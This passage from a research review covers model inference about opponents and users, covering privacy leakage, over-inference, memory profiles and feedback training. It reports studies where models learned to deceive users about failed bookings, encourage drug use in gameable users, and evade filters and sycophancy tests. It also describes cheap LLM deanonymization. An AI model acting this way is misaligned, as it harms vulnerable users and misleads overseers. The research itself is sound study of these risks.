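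The model's belief about its opponent's strategy usually settled before its decision did. The belief typically settled 29% of the way through the reasoning against an opponent that always defected, and 88% of the way through against one that played tit-for-tat. The decision typically settled 98% of the way through.

The model misidentified its opponent's strategy in almost half of the rounds against tit-for-tat. In 94.6% of those rounds, it had correctly identified tit-for-tat earlier in its reasoning, then changed its answer. It mistook tit-for-tat for always-defect more often as rounds of mutual defection accumulated.

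Part of this error was unavoidable because the prompt showed only the last ten rounds, and the two types look identical after ten rounds of mutual defection. A perfect Bayesian reasoner with the same record would have to cooperate to find out which type it faced, like the agent in the earlier worked example.

Against an opponent who chose at random, the model named the right type only 26% of the time but gave the best action an average probability of 87%. Defecting is the best response to random play, and the model tended to defect whenever it was unsure.

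### Winning without inferring

A simple habit can sometimes beat an opponent completely. In the hide-and-seek game from *Beyond Successful Play*, each player picks one of two places every round. The seeker gains a point if the choices match and loses one if they don't, and the hider's scoring is the reverse. Xie and colleagues (not the team that built LILI) ran 20 matches of 50 rounds for each main test. One opponent in the tests repeats its last choice after a win and switches after a loss.

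This opponent stays where it is after winning a round and switches places after losing one, so a seeker can beat it by alternating between the two places. If the seeker has just found the opponent, both switch and the seeker finds it again. If the seeker has just missed, it switches to the place where the opponent has stayed. Alternating also works for a hider. In one set of 20 matches, Qwen2.5-72B scored 48 points in every match, with 49 wins and one loss. It may have worked out the opponent's rule, but a player that simply alternated, knowing nothing about opponents, could have got the same score.

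The same model lost badly to a harder opponent that reasons about how the player learns, averaging −13.0 points as seeker and −16.1 as hider. Larger Qwen2.5 models did not do consistently better against it.

Xie and colleagues also asked models to write down the opponent's strategy, its next move and the best reply before choosing. With this prompt, Qwen2.5-32B scored about 27 points lower as seeker and 32 lower as hider against the opponent that switches after losses. The prompts differed in other ways too, so the request may not explain the whole drop, but the result is consistent with the model having won by habit before. GPT-5.4 scored 9 points higher as hider against the harder opponent, but did not clearly improve as seeker.

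A model can also write a prediction and then make a move that doesn't match it. Before any extra training, Qwen2.5-7B as seeker named the best reply to its own prediction in only 394 of 1,000 rounds, even though the best reply was the same place it had predicted.

A player's tournament rank depends on other players' mistakes as well as its own skill. *MINDGAMES* (2026), an analysis by the organisers and participants of a competition with 944 submitted agents, found that rankings in its hidden-role game could reflect agents' survival of opponents' errors as much as their strategic ability. Instead of scoring wins, Wang and Liu (2025), in *Observer, Not Player*, have a model watch two players of rock-paper-scissors and identify their strategies.

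### Supplying the belief

The harder hide-and-seek opponents are programs that calculate explicit beliefs about the player. The simplest of these learns how often the player chooses each place, and the more advanced ones also account for the possibility that the player may be learning about them. Xie and colleagues could therefore look up an opponent's beliefs at any moment and give them to the model.

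In a test on 54 decisions from six recorded matches, GPT-5.4 chose the best action 36 times (66.7%) when it worked from its own estimate of the opponent's belief, and 52 times (96.3%) when it was given the true belief. It made worse choices with beliefs copied from other matches than with the true ones, so the content of the information mattered.

The supplied belief reveals much of the answer. A seeker that expects the player to be on the left will probably look there, so the player should hide on the right. GPT-5.4 could have applied this rule without understanding how the opponent formed its belief.

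Estimating the belief from the history was much harder. In a separate test with 24 matches, GPT-5.4's estimates were typically off by 16 percentage points, while answering 50% every time would have been off by 11. (These figures, like those below, are square roots of the mean squared errors in the paper.) GPT-5.4 struggled to discover what the opponent was calculating, but it could do the calculation. When the researchers supplied the opponent's exact rules, it reproduced the opponent's action probabilities almost perfectly at 52 of 54 points.

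### Training a model to infer

Training Qwen2.5-7B on examples of good moves improved its play. Against the harder opponent, its average result went from a 13.5-point loss to a 2.3-point win as seeker, and from a 14.4-point loss to a 1.2-point loss as hider. The gains didn't carry over well to a new opponent, GPT-5.4, against which the model lost by an average of 14.7 points as hider. A related version, trained to write down predictions as well as moves, still forecast opponents' actions less accurately than a constant guess of 50%.

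The researchers then trained the model on the opponents' true action probabilities. With the opponent's type and settings in the prompt, its typical error fell from 28 percentage points to 10, compared with 24 for the constant guess. This accuracy depended heavily on the extra information, so they continued training two copies. One always received the type and settings during training, and the other received them in only half of its examples. These were the typical errors on new matches:

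| Further training | Type and settings supplied | History only |
|---|---|---|
| Always supplied | 10 points | 22 points |
| Supplied half the time | 9 points | 18 points |

Training the model without the information improved its forecasts when the information was missing, but its errors were still about twice as large as when it had the information. Forecasts improved for the two more advanced kinds of opponent and got worse for the simplest kind. The researchers tested these forecasts only on recorded matches, so it isn't known whether the model would win more often in live play.

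Reinforcement learning also produced a model that did well against one opponent but not others. After 600 updates, with rewards for correct predictions and suitable replies, the model averaged more than 33 points in both roles against the opponent that switches after losses. It averaged about 1 point or less against the harder opponent, and lost to GPT-5.4 by 8.6 points as seeker and 17.5 as hider. In another run, the model's stated predictions, replies and moves agreed with each other over 99% of the time, but the predictions were worse than the constant guess.

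### Does memory help?

A player who keeps notes can collect evidence over many more rounds than a prompt usually shows. Lin and Hou (2026), in *Readable Minds*, tested this in 20 sessions of Texas Hold'em poker, each up to 100 hands long, with three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 at each table. The agents could keep a memory file between hands in half of the sessions and received strategy advice in half, with five sessions for each of the four combinations.

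Another copy of Claude Sonnet 4 scored the agents' notes from 0 to 5. Notes with nothing about opponents scored 0, and a label such as "aggressive player" scored 2. A prediction of what an opponent would do in a given situation scored 3, and a claim about how the opponent saw the agent scored 5. GPT-4o rescored a sample of 127 notes and gave the same score to 79.5% of them.

Agents with memory files typically wrote predictions by hands 8 to 15, and many later wrote about what opponents thought of them. All ten sessions without memory files scored 0. Lin and Hou conclude that memory is necessary for this kind of opponent modelling, but their design can't show that, because they scored agents on their files and had told the agents without memory not to create any. Under that scoring, an agent without files would have scored 0 even if it tracked every opponent perfectly in its activations.

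The notes weren't clearly accurate either. Lin and Hou compared 56 of the agents' labels with how the opponents played, and 55.4% pointed in the right direction, which is consistent with guessing. The agents did tend to use stronger wording for opponents whose play was more unusual. All the players were copies of one model, so there may have been few lasting differences to find.

Agents with memory files followed a standard cautious strategy in 67% of their opening decisions, compared with 79% for agents given the same advice but no files. Lin and Hou interpret this difference as deliberate exploitation of opponents. Their experiment can't show whether it increased an agent's winnings, because everyone at a table had the same kind of memory and one agent's winnings were another's losses.

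In *Poker Arena*, Singla, Garg and Singh (2026) compared models' winnings in sessions they started with notes from earlier play and sessions they started without notes. Each player began with 1,000 chips. In sessions with notes, GPT-5.4 finished with about 115 more chips than in sessions without them, Kimi K2 with 109 fewer and Claude Opus 4.6 with 43 fewer. With only ten paired sessions per model, none of these differences was statistically significant.

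Old notes can also mislead a player about who it is facing. Poker Arena hides the models' names behind aliases that stay the same only within a session, so a note from an earlier session may describe a different opponent.

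## What language models infer about users and how often they are wrong

Unlike a record of moves in a game, which contains evidence only about how an opponent plays, ordinary writing also contains evidence about who the writer is, often in details the writer would never think to hide. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero et al., 2023) gives the example of a commuter who complains online about always getting stuck at an intersection, waiting for a "hook turn". The commuter doesn't name a city, but GPT-4 correctly inferred Melbourne, where drivers use this unusual manoeuvre.

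### Early measurements

Staab and colleagues asked nine models to infer eight attributes, including age, income and place of birth, from 520 Reddit profiles. The best model was correct about 85% of the time on its first guess and about 95% of the time within three guesses. It cost roughly a hundredth of what human labellers would have cost.

The "correct" answers were the researchers' own conclusions from reading the same profiles, sometimes with the help of a search engine. They assigned only 1,184 of a possible 4,160 labels, so most attributes of most users had no answer to score against. The 85% therefore measures how often a model agreed with a careful human reader on attributes the reader could infer, and it doesn't apply to people whose writing reveals little about them.

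*Language Models Model Us*, an experiment from 2024, used answers that the writers had given about themselves. GPT-3.5 read about 300 words of each person's dating-profile essays and chose between a few labels. The baseline in this table knows only how common each answer is:

| Trait | GPT-3.5 correct | Baseline correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 86% | 50% |
| Ethnicity | 82% | 60% |
| Education | 79% | 56% |
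| Age (up to 30, or older) | 66% | 53% |
| Sexuality | 67% | 93% |

For sexuality, the model would have done much better by ignoring the essays and answering "straight" every time. It gave too much weight to small cues and too little to how common each answer was. For age, it chose the right bracket more often than the baseline but was so overconfident that its Brier score, which penalises confident mistakes, was slightly worse (0.53 compared with 0.50; lower is better). Adjusting the model's probabilities to match how often it was right improved the score to 0.31, which suggests the essays did contain some evidence about age.

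### What real chat histories reveal

The best recent evidence comes from *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026), which studied the complete ChatGPT histories donated by 1,057 users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. Zaman and Garimella knew each user's age, gender and country. They deleted the messages in which users stated facts such as their age or religion, then had Llama-3.3-70B, a model from 2024, make guesses about the users from the remaining messages.

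The F1 score for these guesses combines precision (how often a guess of "woman" is right) and recall (what share of the women the model finds), with 1 as a perfect score. Llama scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket. Always guessing the most common answer would have scored 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23. A much simpler statistical model scored 0.48 for age, so Llama did only slightly better. When Llama's final guess about gender or country was right, that guess had typically stopped changing within the first 5% of the user's messages.

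Errors were much more common for some groups than for others. Llama identified 89% of the men but only 50% of the women, and none of the 59 users aged 45 or over. It placed about half of the Pakistani users in other countries, often the United States or Britain. In the short explanations it wrote before each answer, Llama treated technical questions as a sign of a man and fluent English as a sign of an American. These explanations match the pattern of mistakes, though a model's explanation doesn't necessarily give the real cause of its answer.

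The score for country may be somewhat inflated. The filter checked for statements about age, gender, family role, religion and ethnicity, so mentions of local places or prices may have stayed in the text. Writing in Portuguese was also enough to identify many of the Brazilians.

Personal traits are harder to infer from other kinds of text. In *SPARC*, Tsaprazlis, Yi and colleagues (2026) gave models transcripts of podcast speech and asked whether two speakers had the same sex, age group or accent. On sex, GPT-5-mini was wrong about 38% of the time when the speakers came from different episodes, compared with 50% for guessing. It also beat chance on accent, but the models did little better than chance on age. Comparing two speakers is harder than labelling one, because a mistake about either can make the answer wrong. The age labels, which came from software that analysed the voices, were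 also unreliable. Human listeners agreed with them only 64% of the time.

Personality is even harder to infer. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) cites two earlier studies in which models' estimates from written text correlated at roughly 0.25 to 0.40 with people's own questionnaire scores. A correlation of 0.3 accounts for only 9% of the variation between people. In one of the two studies, the model's stated confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy.

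In all these experiments, researchers asked a model for its guess, so the results don't show whether it would make or use that guess in an ordinary conversation.

### How weak cues add up

A model can usually make a confident guess without a clue as strong as the hook turn, because several weak cues can combine by the same Bayesian rule that an agent uses to infer a partner's type. As a made-up example, suppose 4% of a chatbot's users are teachers, so the odds that a new user is a teacher are 1 to 24. Suppose also that teachers are five times as likely as other users to ask when the spring holidays end, six times as likely to ask for a worksheet on fractions, and four times as likely to complain about losing a Sunday to paperwork. If the new user does all three, the odds are multiplied by 5 × 6 × 4 = 120 and become 120 to 24, so the probability that the user is a teacher rises from 4% to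 83%.

That multiplication assumes that the cues are independent among teachers and among everyone else. But parents also ask about school holidays and worksheets, and a parent who asks about one is likely to ask about the other. If, among people who ask about holidays, teachers are only 1.5 times as likely as others to ask about a worksheet, the product is 30 instead of 120, and the probability that the user is a teacher is about 56%. Counting related cues as separate evidence can lead to overconfidence. So can starting from the wrong base rate, as GPT-3.5's guesses about sexuality suggest.

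Combined cues can also single out an individual. Latanya Sweeney found that postcode, birth date and gender together are enough to identify 87% of the US population. Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, took 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn pages, removed the links and other direct identifiers, and gave a summary of each profile to an AI agent with web search. The agent correctly named 226 of them (67%), named the wrong person 25 times, and gave no name for the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. These profiles were easier to identify than most because people who link to their LinkedIn page aren't trying to hide. The agent could also check its guesses by comparing a candidate's public record with everything in the profile, whereas a chatbot that guesses a user's age usually has nothing to check it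 against.

### Going beyond the evidence

A model can guess correctly about a user by luck, so checking guesses against the truth misses part of the problem. *The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) measures how often models make claims about users that the evidence doesn't support, whether or not the claims are true. Its benchmark, MirageBench, has 150 invented users, each with a profile of 15 attributes, but a model sees only three casual remarks. Twelve models each completed six writing tasks for every user. A separate judge model, Claude Opus 4.7, split the responses into 143,616 claims and put each claim in one of four categories.

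One invented user, Alex, mentions working as a software engineer at a Seattle startup, going rock climbing last weekend, and having a cat that knocked over Alex's coffee that morning. Claims about Alex could fall into any of the categories:

| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Restates what the user said | Alex enjoys rock climbing |
| Reasonable | Adds one common-sense step | Alex drinks coffee |
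| Stereotype | Applies an assumption about a group | Alex's apartment is modern and functional |
| Fabricated | Has no basis in the remarks | Alex is looking for an adventurous partner |

Stereotyped and fabricated claims both count as over-inference. Across models, the share of claims that were over-inferred ranged from 35.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 48.7% for the much smaller Qwen3-8B, with an average of 41.6%. Fabricated claims were about three times as common as stereotyped ones.

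The judge could see Alex's hidden profile but was told to choose each category from the three remarks alone, because those were all the model had. These figures are therefore not error rates. The profile lists science fiction as a hobby, so if a model wrote that Alex loves science fiction because many software engineers do, the claim would be true but would still count as a stereotype. The same guess would be wrong for an engineer who hates science fiction. A reasonable inference can also be false, for instance if Alex had made the coffee for a guest.

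The rate also depends heavily on what the user asks for:

| Task | Over-inference |
|---|---|
| Describe my home | 57.8% |
| Write me a recommendation letter | 48.2% |
| Say what stresses me most | 39.8% |
| Plan a weekend in a new city | 38.7% |
| Write my dating profile | 28.5% |
| Choose me a birthday gift | 27.0% |

A model can choose a gift for a climber from what the climber has said, but it has to make things up to describe a home it knows nothing about. The fabrication rate would have been about 53% with only the first two tasks and about 28% with only the last two. The models were also told to be specific and personalised, and to make the letter convincing. In the weekend task, even the premise that the user is planning a trip counted as fabricated if none of the three remarks mentioned travel. Sun and colleagues accept that this makes the rate an upper bound for tasks of this kind.

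MirageBench is therefore better for comparing models on the same tasks than for estimating how often a chatbot invents things about users in everyday conversation. Someone who asks a chatbot to imagine their apartment presumably knows the answer is a guess. The recommendation letter is more worrying because its recipient cannot tell which achievements the model made up.

The judge seems fairly reliable. A human annotator who didn't know its answers classified 400 of the claims and agreed with it 95% of the time on whether a claim was over-inference. But there was only one annotator and one judge, and the judge is closely related to Claude Opus 4.6, which had the second-lowest rate. Sun and colleagues leave checking with a different judge to future work.

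### Can a model check its own claims?

A possible safeguard is to have the model review its response before saving anything to memory. Sun and colleagues tested this by asking each model to list the claims in its own response and sort them into the same four categories. Qwen3-8B classified 13.0% of its claims as over-inference, while the judge classified 48.7% that way. Kimi K2.5 classified more of its claims as over-inference than the judge did, at 58.2% compared with 43.1%.

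Across the 12 models, those with lower self-reported rates of over-inference tended to have higher rates according to the judge. The rank correlation was −0.60, where −1 would mean exactly reversed rankings. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.90 to +0.06, so there may be no real relationship. Several of the models also come from the same companies, which further weakens the evidence. Sun and colleagues suggest that the models differ in how strictly they apply the labels. If so, a model's self-reported rate may be low only because it applies them leniently.

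Self-audits were more useful for comparing responses from the same model. When one response had more over-inference than the model's median response and another had less, the model's own audit put them in the right order between 58% of the time (Qwen3-8B) and 83% of the time (Qwen3.6-plus), compared with 50% for guessing. For eight of the twelve models, the figure was at least 75%. A company could therefore use a model's audits to decide which of that model's responses to check first, but shouldn't choose a model because it reports few problems.

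### How a guess becomes a profile

A wrong guess about a user does limited damage if it disappears when the conversation ends, but a system with memory can keep it. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Park and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between recording what a user has said and drawing conclusions from it. For example, a user who wants help with an email requesting sick leave has told the chatbot about the request, but the chatbot has to infer anything about the user's job, health or relationship with the manager. If the system stores a conclusion without the message it came from, it can treat that conclusion in a later conversation as something the user said.

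*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* examined 2,050 ChatGPT memories from 65 users. Only 4% of the memories followed a message with an explicit request, such as "remember" or "note that". GPT-4o, acting as judge, classified 77% as stated directly or in other words by the user, 14% as following logically from what the user had said, 5% as weakly supported, and 4% as unsupported. In one weakly supported case, a user asked for bands like Nirvana and ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana". That is probably true, but the user might have been making a playlist for a friend.

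The combined 9% is approximate. The judge had no access to uploaded files, so it may have marked some well-supported memories as unsupported. Its evidence also included earlier memories as well as the user's messages, so a memory that repeated an earlier mistake could look well supported. This second problem probably made little difference to the ratings, which averaged 4.25 out of 5 with the full history and 4.11 with only the user's messages from the current conversation.

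The paper also reports that 84% of the memories are directly grounded in what users wrote, but that figure comes from matching words, which can't show whether a conclusion was justified. For example, "User likes Nirvana" shares most of its words with the request for similar bands.

Even so, these memories were much more faithful than the responses in MirageBench, probably because ChatGPT was mostly recording what people had told it instead of writing about them at length. The data predates the version of ChatGPT's memory that synthesises many conversations in the background. Synthesis makes it easier to draw conclusions that no single message supports, so these figures may not apply to that version.

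Monteiro and colleagues used a research tool to draw inferences from the ChatGPT histories of 18 people, who rated 215 of the inferences and considered 77% accurate. Participants rated 22 (10%) as both inaccurate and uncomfortable. In one case, the tool inferred a lasting habit from a single request. In another, it treated a detail from a job advertisement the user had pasted in as a fact about the user. A further 15 inferences were accurate but unwelcome, including some about sensitive matters such as gender identity. Participants chose half of the rated inferences because they stood out, and the tool chose the rest because they seemed sensitive, so the rated inferences weren't typical.

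Sun and colleagues also ran a small pilot to see how guesses build up. Each model kept a written profile of each of two invented users and updated it over eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5's profiles grew from an average of 18.5 inferred attributes after the first round to 125 after the eighth, while GPT-5.4-nano's stayed at about 15. The growth is partly explained by the setup, since the models were instructed to keep earlier entries unless a new message contradicted them.

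They don't explain why models kept entries that a new message did contradict. In the second round, GPT-5.5 recorded that one user had an "urban professional lifestyle". In the seventh, the user described visiting a big city for fun for the first time, but the entry stayed. The researchers found no case of a model withdrawing an inference because a later message contradicted it. With only two users, the pilot can't show how common this is, but it suggests that a system should record where each entry came from, because an entry marked as a guess would be easier to drop.

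### Can users predict or prevent inferences?

Users can protect themselves by leaving out revealing details only if they recognise them. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Peddinti and colleagues (2025) showed 240 people in the United States short synthetic comments and asked which of eight attributes a language model could infer from each. Every comment revealed one attribute, although the participants didn't know this. They recognised it 48% of the time, compared with 40% for random answers. They did best with location and worst with occupation, which they recognised 21% of the time. Frequent chatbot users did no better than people who rarely used chatbots.

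The researchers then told participants which attribute each comment revealed and asked them to rewrite it. The participants' rewrites stopped a model from inferring the attribute 28% of the time, compared with 50% for ChatGPT, which was given the same information. One commenter reported getting more respect from people for "driving them around" since turning 30, and the model inferred that the commenter was a taxi driver. A participant changed the phrase to giving people rides, which left the clue in place, while ChatGPT removed the mention of driving.

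Paraphrasing was the most common strategy and the least successful. It worked in 37% of the cases that the researchers analysed in detail, compared with 67% for making the text more general and 71% for making it ambiguous. These percentages are useful only for comparing strategies, because the researchers chose similar numbers of successful and unsuccessful rewrites to analyse. The participants were also editing somebody else's comments and might have noticed more in their own.

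Software can do some of this rewriting. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* describes a tool that turns personal statements into general questions. For example, a user's statement that they need to quit cannabis becomes a question about strategies for quitting. More than 94% of the rewritten questions prevented a model from linking the sensitive information to the user. However, this may protect a single message better than a long history. Zaman and Garimella removed explicit self-descriptions from users' histories, but the topics and style of the remaining text were often still enough to identify gender and country.

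Removing a clue also doesn't stop a model from guessing. In Wang and colleagues' study, a privacy tool replaced "my wife" with "a family member" in a comment about holiday photos. The model still inferred that the writer was married, reasoning that people who mention family are often at an age when marriage is common. The rewrite counted as a failure because the guess was correct, although the comment no longer contained good evidence for it.

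## How a model's picture of the user changes its behaviour

A chatbot can explain fractions one way to a nine-year-old and another way to the child's parent if it infers which of them is asking. It can also take more care over a question about painkillers if the user's earlier messages suggest despair. If it treated all these users alike, it would serve most of them badly and could seriously harm the one asking about painkillers.

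It can make sense to act on a protective guess about a user even when the guess is probably wrong. Suppose a service considers giving a child an answer meant for adults nine times as bad as giving an adult an answer meant for children. It should then give the children's answer whenever the chance that the user is a child is above 10%, because the expected harms are equal at 10% ($0.1 \times 9 = 0.9 \times 1$). Near that threshold, about nine in ten users who get the children's answer will be adults.

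Adapting to a guess about the user works only if the model's probabilities are reliable. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six frontier models had to match three short texts to the three real people who wrote them. On an item where a young person had written in a formal style, most of the models were confidently wrong. The case study is small and the item was deliberately hard, but a service that relied on guesses like these could easily mistake an articulate teenager for an adult.

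Knowing about a user can also make a harmful reply pay better than a good one, if the system learns from the user's approval.

### Training a chatbot on its users' approval

Companies have long trained chatbots on ratings from paid annotators. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users cost nothing and reflect what each person likes, so companies have good reasons to use those too. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what a model can learn from such ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and simulated users in four settings:

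| Setting | The user's situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Tells a therapy chatbot about a problem such as drinking or gambling | Encourage the problem behaviour |
| Booking | Wants a ticket or a table, but the booking tool fails and the user can't see the error | Claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice | Asks whether to try something harmful for the first time | Leave out the risks |
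| Politics | Asks about a political topic in a way that reveals their views | Agree strongly, however extreme the views |

Training went in rounds. The model replied to a batch of 160 simulated users, each with a different opening situation. A second language model played the users and rated the replies from 1 to 10. To get a finer score than a whole number, the researchers took the probability $P(k)$ that this second model gave to each rating $k$ and calculated the average:

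$$r = \sum_{k=1}^{10} k\,P(k)$$

The ten conversations with the highest scores counted as thumbs-up and the ten with the lowest as thumbs-down. An algorithm called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) then made the model more likely to write replies like those in the first group and less likely to write ones like those in the second. The next round began with the updated model, and training continued until the ratings stopped rising.

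As with LILI, nobody wrote a reward for influence. At the start, almost all of the model's replies were responsible, except for some in the advice setting. Replies vary, though, so the top ten in each batch could lean slightly towards what the user wanted to hear, and the next batch started from there. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on.

### When only 2% of users are gameable

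A user is *gameable* if a system can use harmful means to get positive feedback from them. In the first experiments every user was gameable, which is unrealistic for therapy, where many people would rate a hard truth above flattery. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users. Even when only 2% were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while treating the rest appropriately.

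Some made-up ratings show why such a small group can matter. Suppose the 2% of users who are gameable rate encouragement 9 and caution 3, while everyone else rates encouragement 2 and caution 8. A model that can't tell the groups apart averages 7.90 by being cautious with everybody and 2.14 by encouraging everybody. If it can identify the gameable users, it can average 8.02 by encouraging them and being cautious with the rest. In this example, harming people increases the reward only because the model can infer who will approve.

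The gain averages just 0.12 points, but it is six points in a conversation with a gameable user, so the low average doesn't make the behaviour hard to learn. Learning it probably depends on how many such conversations the training includes, and a popular chatbot could have a great many even if they were a tiny share of the total.

### How the model told users apart

In the main experiment, the model read a profile of each user that included character traits. The profiles described gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and other users as independent.

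Williams and colleagues tested how user traits affected the replies of a model trained with 10% gameable users. They gave it two profiles of the same invented man, who had been off methamphetamine for three days, was exhausted at work, and asked whether a small dose would get him through the week. When the profile described him as dependent on the chatbot's guidance, the model told him to take the dose. When the profile described him as open to other ways of managing stress, the model urged him not to and suggested exercise or meditation. The profiles were otherwise identical, so the traits must have changed the reply.

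Labelling people "gullible" makes the task look too easy, so the researchers also tried four other kinds of cue, this time with equal numbers of gameable and other users:

- **Clear messages.** With no profile, but a fairly obvious difference in what users wrote, the model learned the harmful behaviour faster than it had with the profiles.
- **Subtle messages.** When the difference was hard to see, the model struggled to separate the users after one message but had no trouble after two.
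- **Identical openings.** When both kinds of user began in exactly the same way, the model had to find out during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others.
- **Favourite colour.** When gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, the model learned to use the colour, and again did so faster than with the original traits.

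The last result suggests that the word "gullible" had provided people with slight protection that a favourite colour does not. Williams and colleagues think the word may have made the model more careful at first, so that it took longer to find the harmful replies that would earn high ratings.

These tests largely answer the objection that the profiles made gameable users too easy to identify. However, half of the users in the tests were gameable. The experiments don't show whether a model would also pick out a 2% minority from faint cues, where a mistaken guess would usually involve a user who dislikes being encouraged.

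### Remedies that backfired

One attempted remedy, mixing standard safety examples into every round of training, had little effect on the harm, even when those examples made up three quarters of the data.

Another approach was to have GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. The researchers tried a general instruction, a list of principles, and a five-point harm scale with a strict cut-off. They also used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best.

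In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded. Instead, the model learned to make users doubt whether they wanted to go, for example by asking if they were sure about New York in this weather. Users who stay at home as a result may never suspect manipulation, whereas they would discover a false booking when they turned up without a ticket.

The filter failed in two ways. In the booking and advice settings, it missed subtle steering, even though the researchers had told it that users couldn't see the booking tool and that hiding an error was deception. In the therapy and politics settings, it removed most of the plainly harmful conversations, but the model became harmful anyway. The remaining conversations were borderline, and the more indulgent ones probably still got better ratings, so training kept making the model more indulgent until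 it behaved in ways the filter would have removed.

Asking the model to reason before replying didn't help either. Its written reasoning usually presented the harmful advice as good for the user. In an extreme test, the profile said that thousands of doctors were certain the drug would kill this particular man. Only one of the model's 20 replies advised him against taking it.

### Why standard tests missed the problem

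Williams and colleagues ran their trained models through published tests for toxicity and for *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The sycophancy tests check, for instance, whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests a wrong one, or praises a poem more if the user says they like it. Training often changed the scores little or not at all, even for models trained only with gameable users. The model trained with 2% gameable users scored the same as the original.

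A quiz question contains no sign that the user is gameable, so it doesn't prompt the model to behave differently. Even a test that used realistic therapy conversations would find harm in only about 2% of them if it sampled users at random. The safety examples made matters worse because they improved the test scores while the model went on encouraging harmful behaviour in therapy, so a company that relied on those scores would have concluded that the examples had worked.

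A language model judge that reads the training conversations can spot the most blatant harm. But it missed much of the subtler steering, as the filter had, and outsiders don't have those conversations.

### Are the simulated users realistic?

The users in these experiments are simulated by language models. The booking tool always fails, and in the advice setting the harmful choice always has a pleasant short-term outcome for the user. Williams and colleagues accept that some of this is unrealistic, but say they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, not to estimate how common it is. They also argue that the 2% result makes realism less important. The result matters if a small minority of real people would reward a chatbot for indulging them.

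They say they didn't use real people because repeatedly deploying a model while it learned to encourage addiction would be expensive and hard to justify ethically. They point instead to a study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead real evaluators about whether answers were correct.

This is good evidence that it can happen, but weaker evidence about whether it would happen in a commercial product, because the model was trained only to raise the simulated ratings. Companies combine user ratings with other rewards, and real users rate responses rarely and inconsistently. On the other hand, a real chatbot may have months of conversation to learn from instead of a short profile.

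### Do larger models behave better?

Williams and colleagues saw the same harm emerge in Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) found a less simple effect of size in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*. They trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters in versions of the therapy, advice and politics settings, with equal numbers of gameable and other users, and measured how much more harmfully each model treated the gameable ones.

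Larger models targeted gameable users less in therapy (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and targeting) but more in advice and politics (+0.81 and +0.72). To find out why, Eshuijs and colleagues changed the advice setting step by step to resemble therapy. Telling the model it was a therapist alone removed the link between size and targeting. The pattern came close to the one in therapy only after they also stated users' vulnerability in the prompt and removed the differences in how the two groups wrote.

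They interpret this to mean that larger models respond better to a plain statement that someone is vulnerable, but are also better at noticing and exploiting a tone that asks for approval. If so, telling a capable model that a user is vulnerable could protect the user, while letting the model infer it from their writing could expose them to exploitation.

Safety training, rather than size, provided the protection in therapy. Two models with about 7 billion parameters and no such training became roughly as exploitative as the smallest chatbots. The training algorithm may matter too. The one used here compares five replies to the same message, so it can't reinforce a harmful reply that the model almost never gives. The version of KTO that Williams and colleagues used picks the best ten conversations out of 160, which makes a rare harmful reply more likely to be reinforced.

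Checking a model before training did little to predict how it would behave afterwards. Three of the Qwen models treated the two groups of users the same before training, yet one of them became more exploitative than the smallest models in its family. Of seven published safety tests, only a sycophancy test strongly predicted which models would become exploitative, and only in the advice setting. All 11 models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, so it remains unclear whether these findings apply to frontier systems.

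### What happened to ChatGPT in April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

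OpenAI gave a fuller account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward that had been limiting sycophancy. It had also seen users' stored memories worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that they did so broadly.

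Automated tests of the new model looked good, and the small number of users who tried it liked it, but some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI tested how its models answered questions about suicide and health, but its release process did not include a test for sycophancy. It launched the update despite the testers' concerns because the trial users liked it, although users' approval was one of the causes of the problem.

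The episode supports two of Williams and colleagues' findings: that user ratings can reward agreeableness, and that ordinary tests can miss the result. ChatGPT became more sycophantic with users in general, so the episode isn't evidence that it singled out vulnerable people. The breadth of the change is also why so many users noticed it within days. A change that affected only one user in fifty would have been much harder to notice.

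### Does memory make assistants more agreeable?

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) later measured the effect of memory directly in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. They had 38 students use a chatbot as they normally would for two weeks. They then asked five models about ten personal conflicts in which the person asking had behaved badly, according to a Reddit community that judges such stories. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't hint that the person had done anything wrong.

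Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a sycophantic reply 30% of the time when it had no information about the user. Adding a short profile drawn from a student's chats raised that rate by about 45 percentage points. The increase was 33 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini, while GPT-5.1 showed no significant change.

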